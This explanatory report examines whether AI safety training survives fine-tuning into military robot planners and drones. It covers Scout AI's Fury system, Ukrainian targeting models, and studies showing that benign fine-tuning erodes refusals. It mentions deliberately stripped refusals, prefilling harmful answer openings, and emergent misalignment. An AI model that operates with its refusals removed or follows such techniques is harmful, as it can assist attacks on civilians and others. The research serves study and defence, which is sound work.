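# Safety training in general-purpose AI models after fine-tuning for battlefield robots

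## Safety training, robot foundation models and the military systems built on them

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. Chat assistants are built on such models. Before release, a developer usually trains the model to decline harmful requests and act on stated values, then tests how well the training worked. Since about 2023, robot builders have taken the same kind of model and trained it further to output plans or movements, and a few companies now do this for armed forces. The further training can change the parameters that produced the refusals and the values, so either could be lost, and the earlier test results may no longer describe the model that ends up in the robot.

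No public experiment found so far measures a model at every step of that chain, from chat assistant to weapon. Partial measurements exist for chat models that researchers fine-tuned, for household and laboratory robots, and for text models for military staff. Applying a result from one of these to another is an inference, and sometimes a weak one.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a high probability to whatever token comes next. Written out, training minimises

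−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. The product of this stage continues text. It will continue a recipe or a bomb-making manual, because the formula rewards accurate continuation and nothing else.

The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer continues training the same weights on requests paired with good answers, usually summing the loss over only the answer's tokens. Afterwards the model responds to a question, whereas before it might have added more questions in the same style. Instruction tuning is a type of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model's weights on a smaller, specialised dataset.

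Safety training is the training after the initial learning phase that makes a model refuse harmful requests and act on stated values. Part of it works like instruction tuning, with examples in which the right answer to a harmful request is a polite no. Another part uses comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring function r to those choices and then adjusts the model to maximise, on average,

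r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

for requests x and answers y. The KL term measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. It keeps the model from wandering off while it chases a high score. A company that later fine-tunes the model for its own purposes can add a similar penalty, tied to the safety-trained version, but ordinary fine-tuning has none.

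Value training is a part of safety training that aims to shape how a model judges and chooses across situations, beyond teaching it to refuse listed requests. Developers might train the model on written principles, or on worked dilemmas that give reasons for preferring one action over another.

A model's refusals and values come from the same weights as its grammar and knowledge of geography, so safety training does not create a separate component that an engineer could identify and leave unchanged. Commercial chat services often add separate programs that screen requests and answers, but those run on the provider's servers. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights gets whatever refusals training produced, but not the provider's screening.

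### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Typically, an image encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text. A VLM can describe a road, but to drive along it, it has to become a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

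Nominal's *Mission Brief*, a customer story from a company that sells data software to robot builders, sets out the usual recipe. The builder starts from a VLM and fine-tunes it on a large dataset in which natural-language instructions line up in time with camera images and the robot's telemetry (its record of speed, steering and the like). Nominal credits Google DeepMind with pioneering the approach in 2023, on a model for handling objects. In its simplest form the training minimises

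−Σ log p(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

where aₜ is the movement in the demonstration at time t, oₜ is what the cameras saw and ℓ is the instruction. Designs differ in how they represent movement, and the formula changes with them. The language model or VLM at the start of the process is the backbone. The part that turns the backbone's internal state into movement commands is the action head.

The formula has the same form as the one for pretraining, and it doesn't account for harm either. Each example pairs an instruction with somebody carrying it out. The dataset has no examples in which the right response to an instruction was to stay put, unless the builder adds them. If a change to the weights improves the driving but weakens refusals, the training procedure registers only the improvement. Refusals might still survive, because nothing in the driving data pushes against them either, but the only way to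 find out is to measure them.

Robot builders already know a broader version of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. For example, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that learns to grasp cups can get worse at answering questions about pictures. A common remedy is co-training, or mixing the original kind of data with the new data to preserve earlier abilities. The result depends on the data in the mix, so captioned photographs may preserve image recognition without preserving the model's refusals of harmful requests.

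Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even though it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, with B and A both thin. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. Removing BA restores the original model and its refusals, but the robot runs on W + BA, so keeping W fixed does not guarantee that the robot will still refuse.

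Nominal also describes in unusual detail how one military robot company, Scout AI, collects its data. An operator on a test drive talks into a microphone, and software attaches the transcribed words to the video and telemetry from that moment. The comments are mundane, such as "Reverse into a K-turn" or a warning of steep terrain ahead. Engineers later correct the start and end times, add detail and feed the result back into training. Operators also go back and record what they were thinking at the time, so that the system can learn to reason as they do. Annotators critique the system's behaviour in what Nominal calls RLHF workflows.

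A company can do a great deal of RLHF without doing any safety training. The people giving feedback at a chat company spend some of their time judging whether answers are harmful, but those at Scout AI judge driving, going by the examples Nominal published.

### What might carry over

People who ask whether "safety" survives fine-tuning can mean the model's refusals, its values or its test results, and an answer about one of these may not hold for the others.

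A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request, which in a robot means withholding the requested action. Refusals are fairly easy to count. A tester can give the model 100 harmful requests and record how many it declines, then give it 100 harmless ones to check that it isn't declining everything.

A model's values matter in situations that no list of forbidden requests covers. For example, a vehicle might be ordered to take the fastest route to a checkpoint when that route runs through a crowded market. The order contains no harmful request to refuse, so whether the vehicle slows down, goes around or asks for guidance depends on how the model weighs things the order left out. A model could lose either its refusals or this judgement and keep the other. Without refusals, it might accept every order but carry each one out with care. Without the judgement, it might decline to answer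 a typed question about explosives but still drive straight through the market.

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model's values worse. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In the standard demonstration, researchers fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code and then got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

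Researchers can examine a robot model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on them to test what information they carry. If a probe can still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions but the robot's arm carries out both, the model has kept the distinction but no longer acts on it. That fault probably calls for a different repair than losing the distinction itself.

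An evaluation result describes one set of weights under one set of test conditions. If a developer reports that a model declined 95 of 100 harmful requests and a robot company then fine-tunes that model, the score is still true of the old weights, but it is only a guess for the new ones until somebody runs the test again. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Even repeating the test may not be enough, because the original probably asked for text and scored text, while a VLA outputs movement, so the test may never have covered what the robot does.

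### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, offers a detailed public example of a military system with foundation models inside. Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded it in 2024. It came out of secrecy in April 2025 with $15 million in seed money, according to Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* (2025), and with two prototypes, a ground vehicle called G01 and a drone called A01. Both ran on a VLA that the company named Fury. (Anduril's FQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft for the US Air Force, also carries the name Fury, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) notes. It is a different product from a different company.)

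In August 2025 the US Army signed agreements with Scout AI and two other firms to put self-driving software on infantry vehicles. John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, put their total value at about $15.5 million. Scout AI (2025) described its contribution as a "fully learned, camera-only" system using VLA reasoning, unlike older software, whose rules engineers write by hand. Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026) reports that the Army has since moved the trials to the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, and that Scout AI confirmed in August 2026 that it was still taking part. The programme covers driving across rough ground and involves no decisions to attack.

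In February 2026, Scout AI made public a demonstration in which it gave a written order to a system called Fury Orchestrator at a site in central California. According to the technology news site TechSpot, which drew on reporting by Wired, a model with more than 100 billion parameters interpreted the order, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. Those smaller models issued their own commands to the software that steers and flies the machines. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for the target, an unarmed truck. One of the drones detonated an explosive charge on impact.

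The division of labour makes sense given the hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory just to store them, which is a lot for a small drone. A model with 10 billion needs 20 gigabytes, which compression can cut to about five.

Scout AI's own press release (2026) gives more detail about the top layer and less about the explosion. The commander states an objective, and the Orchestrator drafts a mission plan and submits it for approval before executing it. It then assigns each vehicle a task in ordinary language, monitors the video and telemetry, and changes the plan as things develop. To control machines from different manufacturers, it reads their documentation and writes commands in JSON, a structured text format for exchanging data. The underlying flight controllers and driving software are unchanged.

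It is unclear how much the human did. TechSpot reported that the strike sequence ran without real-time human intervention, while the press release described a human operator "in the loop for supervision". Both can be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched. But two months later, in a funding announcement carried by IC News, Scout AI described the same sort of mission as "fully autonomous, end-to-end". The company seems to emphasize either the human or the autonomy depending on its audience.

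The name Fury has also referred to different things, and this matters more for the question of refusals. In 2025 it meant a VLA that issues motor commands to a vehicle. In the 2026 release, the Fury foundation model is a planner that writes text and leaves the control software unchanged. Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, an article for a trade magazine on uncrewed systems, merges the two and describes the Orchestrator as using a VLA. The public accounts don't establish whether the models of around 10 billion parameters are VLAs of the 2025 kind or language models that call on existing autopilots. TechSpot's description, in which they send sub-commands to a separate "flight control AI", fits the latter somewhat better for the drones.

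Scout AI does not name a base model in its releases. According to TechSpot, Adcock told Wired that the company takes "hyperscaler" foundation models, those of the very large technology companies, and retrains them away from general conversation until the result is "a warfighter". Wired reported that the large model is an open-source one with its restrictions removed. Both descriptions can be true, because some of the very large companies publish their models' weights. TechSpot wrote only that such models "may be stripped of built-in constraints".

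If Wired's description is right, the planner is a poor test of whether refusals survive military fine-tuning, because somebody removed them on purpose. It would still be evidence of demand, since the builder of a strike system judged a general-purpose model's refusals to be an obstacle. It doesn't show what happened to the model's broader values, because a procedure that removes refusals need not remove all the other effects of safety training. It also provides no evidence about the smaller models on the vehicles.

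Otis, the chief technology officer, told reporters that the software operates under defined rules of engagement and in line with the Geneva Conventions. TechSpot doesn't report how. The rules might be in the training data, in the written instructions the planner receives with each mission, or in ordinary code that checks its output, or the commander might be the one who applies them. The model would have learned the rules only if they were in the training data.

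On 29 April 2026 Scout AI announced $100 million in new funding, led by Align Ventures and Draper Associates. The company had 34 staff and had booked $11 million in defence contracts in its first year, according to IC News. GovCon Wire's *Scout AI Raises $100M in Series A Funding Round* reported that the money would go into larger core models and into getting several AI agents to work together. "Some AI companies are stepping back from defense," Adcock said in the announcement. "We're stepping up." At the time of the truck demonstration, the company expected the system to need at least another year of development, which meant it would be ready to deploy in early 2027 at the soonest.

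### Where a refusal could act

Suppose a commander types an instruction to find and destroy an ambulance at a crossroads. Scout AI has reported no test of such an order, so this account of how it would pass down through the system is based on the published design.

The planner is the layer most like a chat model. It receives a sentence and produces text, so a refusal learned in chat has a fair chance of being triggered by the same sort of input and taking the same form, with the planner writing an objection instead of a plan. The vehicles act only on commands, so they would not move. But if the planner writes an objection and then writes the commands anyway, the software below reads only the commands, and the vehicles move. A tester who looked only at the text might score that as a refusal.

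The models on the vehicles receive parts of the mission. One might be told to fly to a set of coordinates, look for a white van and follow it. Nothing in that instruction is harmful, so even a model that reliably refuses to attack ambulances would have no reason to decline it. The planner may have had only the commander's description, but the drone has a camera, so the onboard model is probably the part of the system best placed to detect a red cross on the van's roof. A refusal may therefore require both the intent given to the planner and the images from the drone.

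Refusing is also harder if the onboard model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It outputs movements, so unless its designers gave it another output channel, it could refuse only through a movement or the absence of one, and a drone in flight can't simply do nothing.

Below that, the autopilot and the drive software turn numbers into motor currents. Engineers can code limits into this software, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the vehicle may not cross. Retraining the models above would not change these limits, which have no bearing on whether safety training lasted.

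Scout AI describes two other safeguards. The commander can reject a plan, which can stop a strike. The Orchestrator enforces fleet-wide constraints on timing, mission phases and who has authority over what, which may also be able to stop one. These aren't refusals by the model in the sense used here either, and a system could have both even if none of the base model's safety training remained. Conversely, the planner's refusals could be intact in a system where no human reviews its plans. An assurance that a system "has safeguards" could refer to any of these.

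An army also won't want every refusal to work, because it would consider a planner defective if it declined to attack a legitimate military target. People disagree about which refusals should remain, and that dispute is separate from the technical question of which ones do.

### Drones with no safety-trained model inside

Much of the AI now used on the battlefield is very different from Fury. A narrow target detector, for example, is a network that takes in a video frame and outputs labels, such as "tank" or "truck", with their positions. It takes no instructions and writes no sentences. Nobody gave it safety training because it receives no requests that it could refuse, so it has none to lose in fine-tuning.

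Ukraine is the largest example. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. It describes an industry that trains small models on small datasets and avoids large all-purpose ones. The small models run on cheap chips with little computing power, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the other side changes its camouflage. Firms sell single functions as modules, often smaller than a bar of soap, that fit many kinds of drone. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, similarly wrote in June 2025 that machine learning is easier to put on a drone when the task is specific and predictable, such as locking on to a target, and needs little memory or processing.

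The most common of these functions is last-mile targeting, in which a pilot picks out a target on the screen and the drone keeps flying at it after jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent called this "fairly simple machine vision software" and compared it to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

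One Ukrainian team's experience shows how retraining goes when the model is narrow. The Avengers group, now part of the defence ministry's work on its Delta battlefield-awareness system, began in 2022 by training models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north, the roads emptied and the models lost most of their usefulness. The team moved to drone footage and found that several small models, each for one kind of source, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. It also built a separate set of test images with no overlap with the training data, including tanks in different colours, tanks in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. Repeating this test after each retraining is a sensible way to check whether the model still finds tanks.

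The ministry has since opened the data to manufacturers through a platform called Avengers Labs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that a system trained on this material analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Commercial suppliers sell similar data. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes a collection from the American firm Enabled Intelligence, labelled for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. A company could in principle fine-tune a VLM on such footage, but these labels are the kind a detector needs, and Enabled Intelligence named no foundation model in connection with them.

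"Narrow" describes the model, not how much the weapon does unaided. According to Euromaidan Press, models trained on the Avengers data can also support a drone that searches a defined area and detects targets independently, following set mission logic. Such a drone may have more independence in choosing a target than Fury had in February, when a commander named the objective and approved the plan. For now, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons*, maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets. The ministry also counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI-enabled drones and wants computer vision on every drone at the front. These developments can raise serious worries about control, but those worries don't concern refusals lost in fine-tuning.

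The two kinds of system differ in whether developers taught the model to decline requests, not in whether they pretrained it. CSIS found Ukrainian engineers building on open-source computer vision models, which often come pretrained on large image collections. A detector built this way goes through pretraining and fine-tuning, as a VLA does, but without the safety training in between.

One machine can also contain both kinds. A planner like Fury's writes commands for whatever vehicle it is connected to, and that vehicle may well find its target with a small detector and fly with a conventional autopilot. In such a system, a learned refusal could have survived only in the planner.

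## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own examples usually minimises the same loss as in instruction tuning,

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for a request and y for the answer the company wants. Safety training enters this calculation in only one place, the starting value of θ. As in a VLA's training, nothing in the formula registers a lost refusal, so the training curve can look perfectly healthy while refusals disappear.

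That explains why nothing protects refusals, but not why they get worse. A dataset of cooking questions doesn't teach anybody to build bombs. The trouble is that the weights that produce a recipe also help to produce a refusal. Write R(θ) for the refusal loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to a refusal after a harmful request. Each training step subtracts η times the gradient of L from the weights, where η is the learning rate, and to a first approximation this changes R by

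ΔR ≈ −η ∇R · ∇L

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step does not affect refusals. If they point in partly opposite directions, which researchers call gradient conflict, the product is negative, R rises and refusals become less likely.

In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, so the first steps of fine-tuning may avoid the directions that matter for refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that later steps can still turn toward those directions, because the gradient changes as the weights move and the new task's loss is curved. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so a run twice as long does sixteen times the damage. In most measured runs, however, refusals drop quickly at first and then level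 off. The gradual turning may be real, but it probably doesn't cause most of the damage in short runs.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which helps explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals so quickly. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, began 96.1 percent of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The rest of the refusal depends mostly on ordinary language patterns, because text that begins with an apology rarely continues with harmful instructions.

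The researchers tested this on the Llama-2 base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they began the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1 percent of the time.

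To see how deep the training reaches, they took harmful answers and fed them token by token to both models. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions,

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · ln [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and "aligned" means safety-trained. Dₖ is zero if the two models predict the same thing. For both the Llama and the Gemma models (Gemma is Google's open family), it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

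A small example with invented numbers shows what this means. Suppose a model can do only two things at each position, turn to a refusal or carry on with the harmful answer. At the first token the aligned model gives these options probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Then

D₁ = 0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90) ≈ 2.17 − 0.12 = 2.05

At the tenth token, after nine tokens of harmful answer, the aligned model gives 0.05 and 0.95, and the base model 0.02 and 0.98:

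D₁₀ = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.046 − 0.030 = 0.016

The divergence at the first token is more than a hundred times larger. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the prediction of that token, raising the probability of a harmful opening from 0.04 to 0.60. If the model finishes 95 percent of the harmful answers it starts, the share of requests that end in a harmful answer rises from 3.8 percent to 57 percent.

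Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness of safety training to the training examples. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the later parts contain almost nothing to penalise.

The same paper suggests why harmless data disturbs these tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat had also learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many task datasets go straight to the answer, including Samsum (dialogues with summaries) and SQL Create Context (questions with database queries). The model gives those abrupt openings a low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest on the first few tokens. The hypothesis is that large corrections to how the model opens a summary also change how it opens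 a refusal.

On Samsum, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.1 percent in the first ten training steps, and was only 25.5 percent after more than 600 steps. In a separate comparison, the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at the full rate. The Samsum run then ended at 3.8 percent harmful answers instead of 23.4 percent, and the summaries were just as good. Such a large effect from changing ten steps is hard to explain if refusals wear away evenly over a run.

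However, a model that begins with a refusal can still go on to produce harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a 7-billion-parameter coding model after fine-tuning on harmful data. They selected 32 requests for which the model still put at least 90 percent probability on a refusal opening, and it produced harmful content for 22 of them. Harmful training data may do deeper damage than harmless data, so this result doesn't overturn the account above, but a tester who reads only the first words of an answer could miss the harmful content. Safety training also need not be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method at positions 20 to 100 of an answer.

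### The first measurements, in 2023

A year before offering this explanation, several of the same researchers documented the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. They put the requests to two chat models before and after fine-tuning the models for a single pass on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

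| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The last of the five rows is the closest to robotics. The researchers attached an image encoder to Llama-2, making it a vision-language model (VLM), and then trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. Its refusals weakened even though it had not been trained to control a robot.

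For Llama-2 the researchers used the officially recommended settings, so the loss wasn't a product of careless training. It also wasn't even across topics. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and on every dataset, so a short test on the wrong topics could have missed much of it. (Anyone who holds a model's open weights can also remove its refusals on purpose, and cheaply.)

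### What newer experiments found

The recent replications use open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. That range includes the size reported for the models on Scout AI's vehicles, but the company's planner is much larger. The papers also use different requests and judges, so results are best compared within a paper.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly with LoRA, on five harmless datasets with three random seeds each. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge its responses for compliance. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

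How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, it listed the stages of a heist, but after 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it still refused. Among the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. GSM8K and the medical questions of MedQA mostly changed compliance by no more than a few points.

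A dataset that trains a mission planner on orders paired with plans would resemble Alpaca, because every example is an instruction with an answer that fulfils it. A dataset for one narrow task is more like GSM8K. Both comparisons are guesses extrapolated from chat models.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on how many weights training can change, and this effect varies with the number of examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, either changing every weight (full fine-tuning) or using LoRA, which trains far fewer weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely.

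| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals dramatically, but it also damaged the models in other ways. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, not far above guessing. A company would probably notice and discard such a model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because Llama answered almost half of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3 percent on MMLU, so anyone who tested only its general ability would have approved it.

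Cao and colleagues found a smaller gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On the three instruction datasets, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B ended between 34 and 59 percent with LoRA and between 54 and 84 percent with full fine-tuning. LoRA seems to slow the loss of refusals without preventing it. This fits the "safe basin" idea, in which a safety-trained model tolerates small changes to its weights but fails once training has moved them far enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews this explanation along with several others.

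The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, higher rates and smaller batches generally did more harm to safety. *DataRx* (2026) found that the higher of two learning rates usually also gave better accuracy on the new task, so a builder who tunes for performance will tend to pick the riskier setting. The paper also suggests that earlier studies may have understated the danger of training on specific tasks, because they used strongly safety-trained models and low learning rates.

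Longer fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) followed four small models through five passes over datasets whose answers they could check. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two, then less common again. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the rate of harmful answers ended roughly where it had started. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a company would be likely to use the last version.

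How much fine-tuning weakens refusals can vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' grid of experiments, compliance across three runs with the same model, data and settings differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B ended at 10, 13 and 36 percent compliance after three runs on Code-Alpaca that differed only in the random seed. Regression testing is therefore necessary even when the data and settings stay the same.

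Prompt format is the factor with the least evidence behind it. Each dataset in the 2023 study came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a request. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same in training and testing so that it couldn't account for the change in refusals. Cao and colleagues put every dataset into the model's own chat template. These choices help isolate the effect of training, but they leave open how much a change of format adds to the weakening. This matters for robots because their planners may well receive orders in a format that wasn't used in safety training.

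After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe text, marked many of these answers as unsafe. An answer like "B" doesn't help anyone build a bomb, so part of the measured harm came from the models losing the ability to hold a conversation. The measured effect of fine-tuning also depended on which set of harmful requests the researchers used, and on whether the judge looked for harm or for a failure to refuse.

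### Where refusals held, and which explanation fits

Of the 138 models in the largest grid, 54 stayed within ten points of their original scores. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 0.7 percent before. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Samsum raised Gemma-1.1-7B's rate from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, while the same dataset took Llama-2's to 23.4 percent. Gemma's refusals may be harder to weaken, but the researchers also trained it at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model itself made the difference.

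Fine-tuning on maths data is not reliably safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses from LoRA training on GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, which was unharmed in the larger grid. In that grid, training on GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance with harmful requests from 1 percent to between 24 and 36 percent, depending on the seed.

Fine-tuning appears to weaken refusals without making a model forget the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues trained each linear probe on the original model, froze it and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds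 of request had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent where they had held.

So the models still distinguish harmful requests, but they start to answer from a different state. Some of the distinction may be lost, however. On requests from sources the probe had never seen, the separation at the request between harmful and harmless cases fell to 84 percent of its original value where refusals had weakened. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models retain the distinction, since it reports an internal signal of harmfulness that grows clearer the further a model gets into a harmful answer.

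Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by intervening on a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, after which it answered 59.6 percent of harmful requests. Making its answers start with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut that to 2.1 percent without changing the weights. Ten safety examples were enough to bring it to zero. They also copied the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for a refusal opening. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the opening whatever had gone wrong in earlier layers.

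Fine-tuning may weaken refusals partly because the training data resembles requests that the model should refuse. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training examples, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 that matched least. The model gave unsafe answers 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent after training on 100 random examples. Resemblance matters, but avoiding it left most of the damage in place. With a second ranking method the advantage was smaller, and in the version with the most safety training, the examples ranked safest led to more unsafe answers than random ones did (70.6 percent against 63.4).

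How much a dataset weakens refusals probably depends on how it fits the habits of a particular model, which nobody can judge from the dataset alone. Code-Alpaca weakened refusals in most models, even though programming instructions have little in common with requests to rob a bank. Like Alpaca and Dolly, it consists of open-ended instructions with direct answers, so style seems to explain more than topic does. But in OLMo-2-13B, GSM8K did far more damage than Code-Alpaca. GSM8K's answers also begin without pleasantries, so a conflict between how the dataset and the model open their answers can't be the full explanation, or GSM8K would have done similar damage in every model.

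Adding to the original safety training did not reliably preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues made two further versions of each model, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, all four versions answered none of the harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to 75.4 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 85.7 percent for the version with 256 extra examples and 59.6 percent for the one with 10,000. In Qwen2.5-7B, both versions with extra safety training did worse than the ordinary model. The rate was 72.4 percent with 256 extra examples and 67.5 percent with 10,000, compared with 63.6 percent for the ordinary model.

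Elasticity, another explanation in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, would predict something like this. Pretraining uses so much more data than safety training that further training tends to move a model back toward its pretrained behaviour, and a few thousand more refusals make little difference.

Weak safety training does seem to make the loss of refusals worse. *DataRx* reports that a Mistral model, which had the poorest refusals to begin with, lost much more than the others even at the cautious learning rate. Size might also help. In Cao and colleagues' grid, Qwen3-32B lost less than the smaller models in its family on most instruction data, though the developer had also trained those smaller models by a different method. But even a model that starts with strong refusals can lose many of them. OLMo-2-13B complied with only 1 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and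 48 percent after one run on Dolly.

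## Whether value training lasts longer than refusal training

A model that has lost its refusals might still behave well if its values survived, and there is an intuitive argument that they should. Refusals depend largely on the first few words of an answer, but training on reasons covers far more text. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong, and not only to refuse to help with it, should also behave well in situations that nobody thought to list. That judgement doesn't depend on any single opening phrase, so it should be harder to train away.

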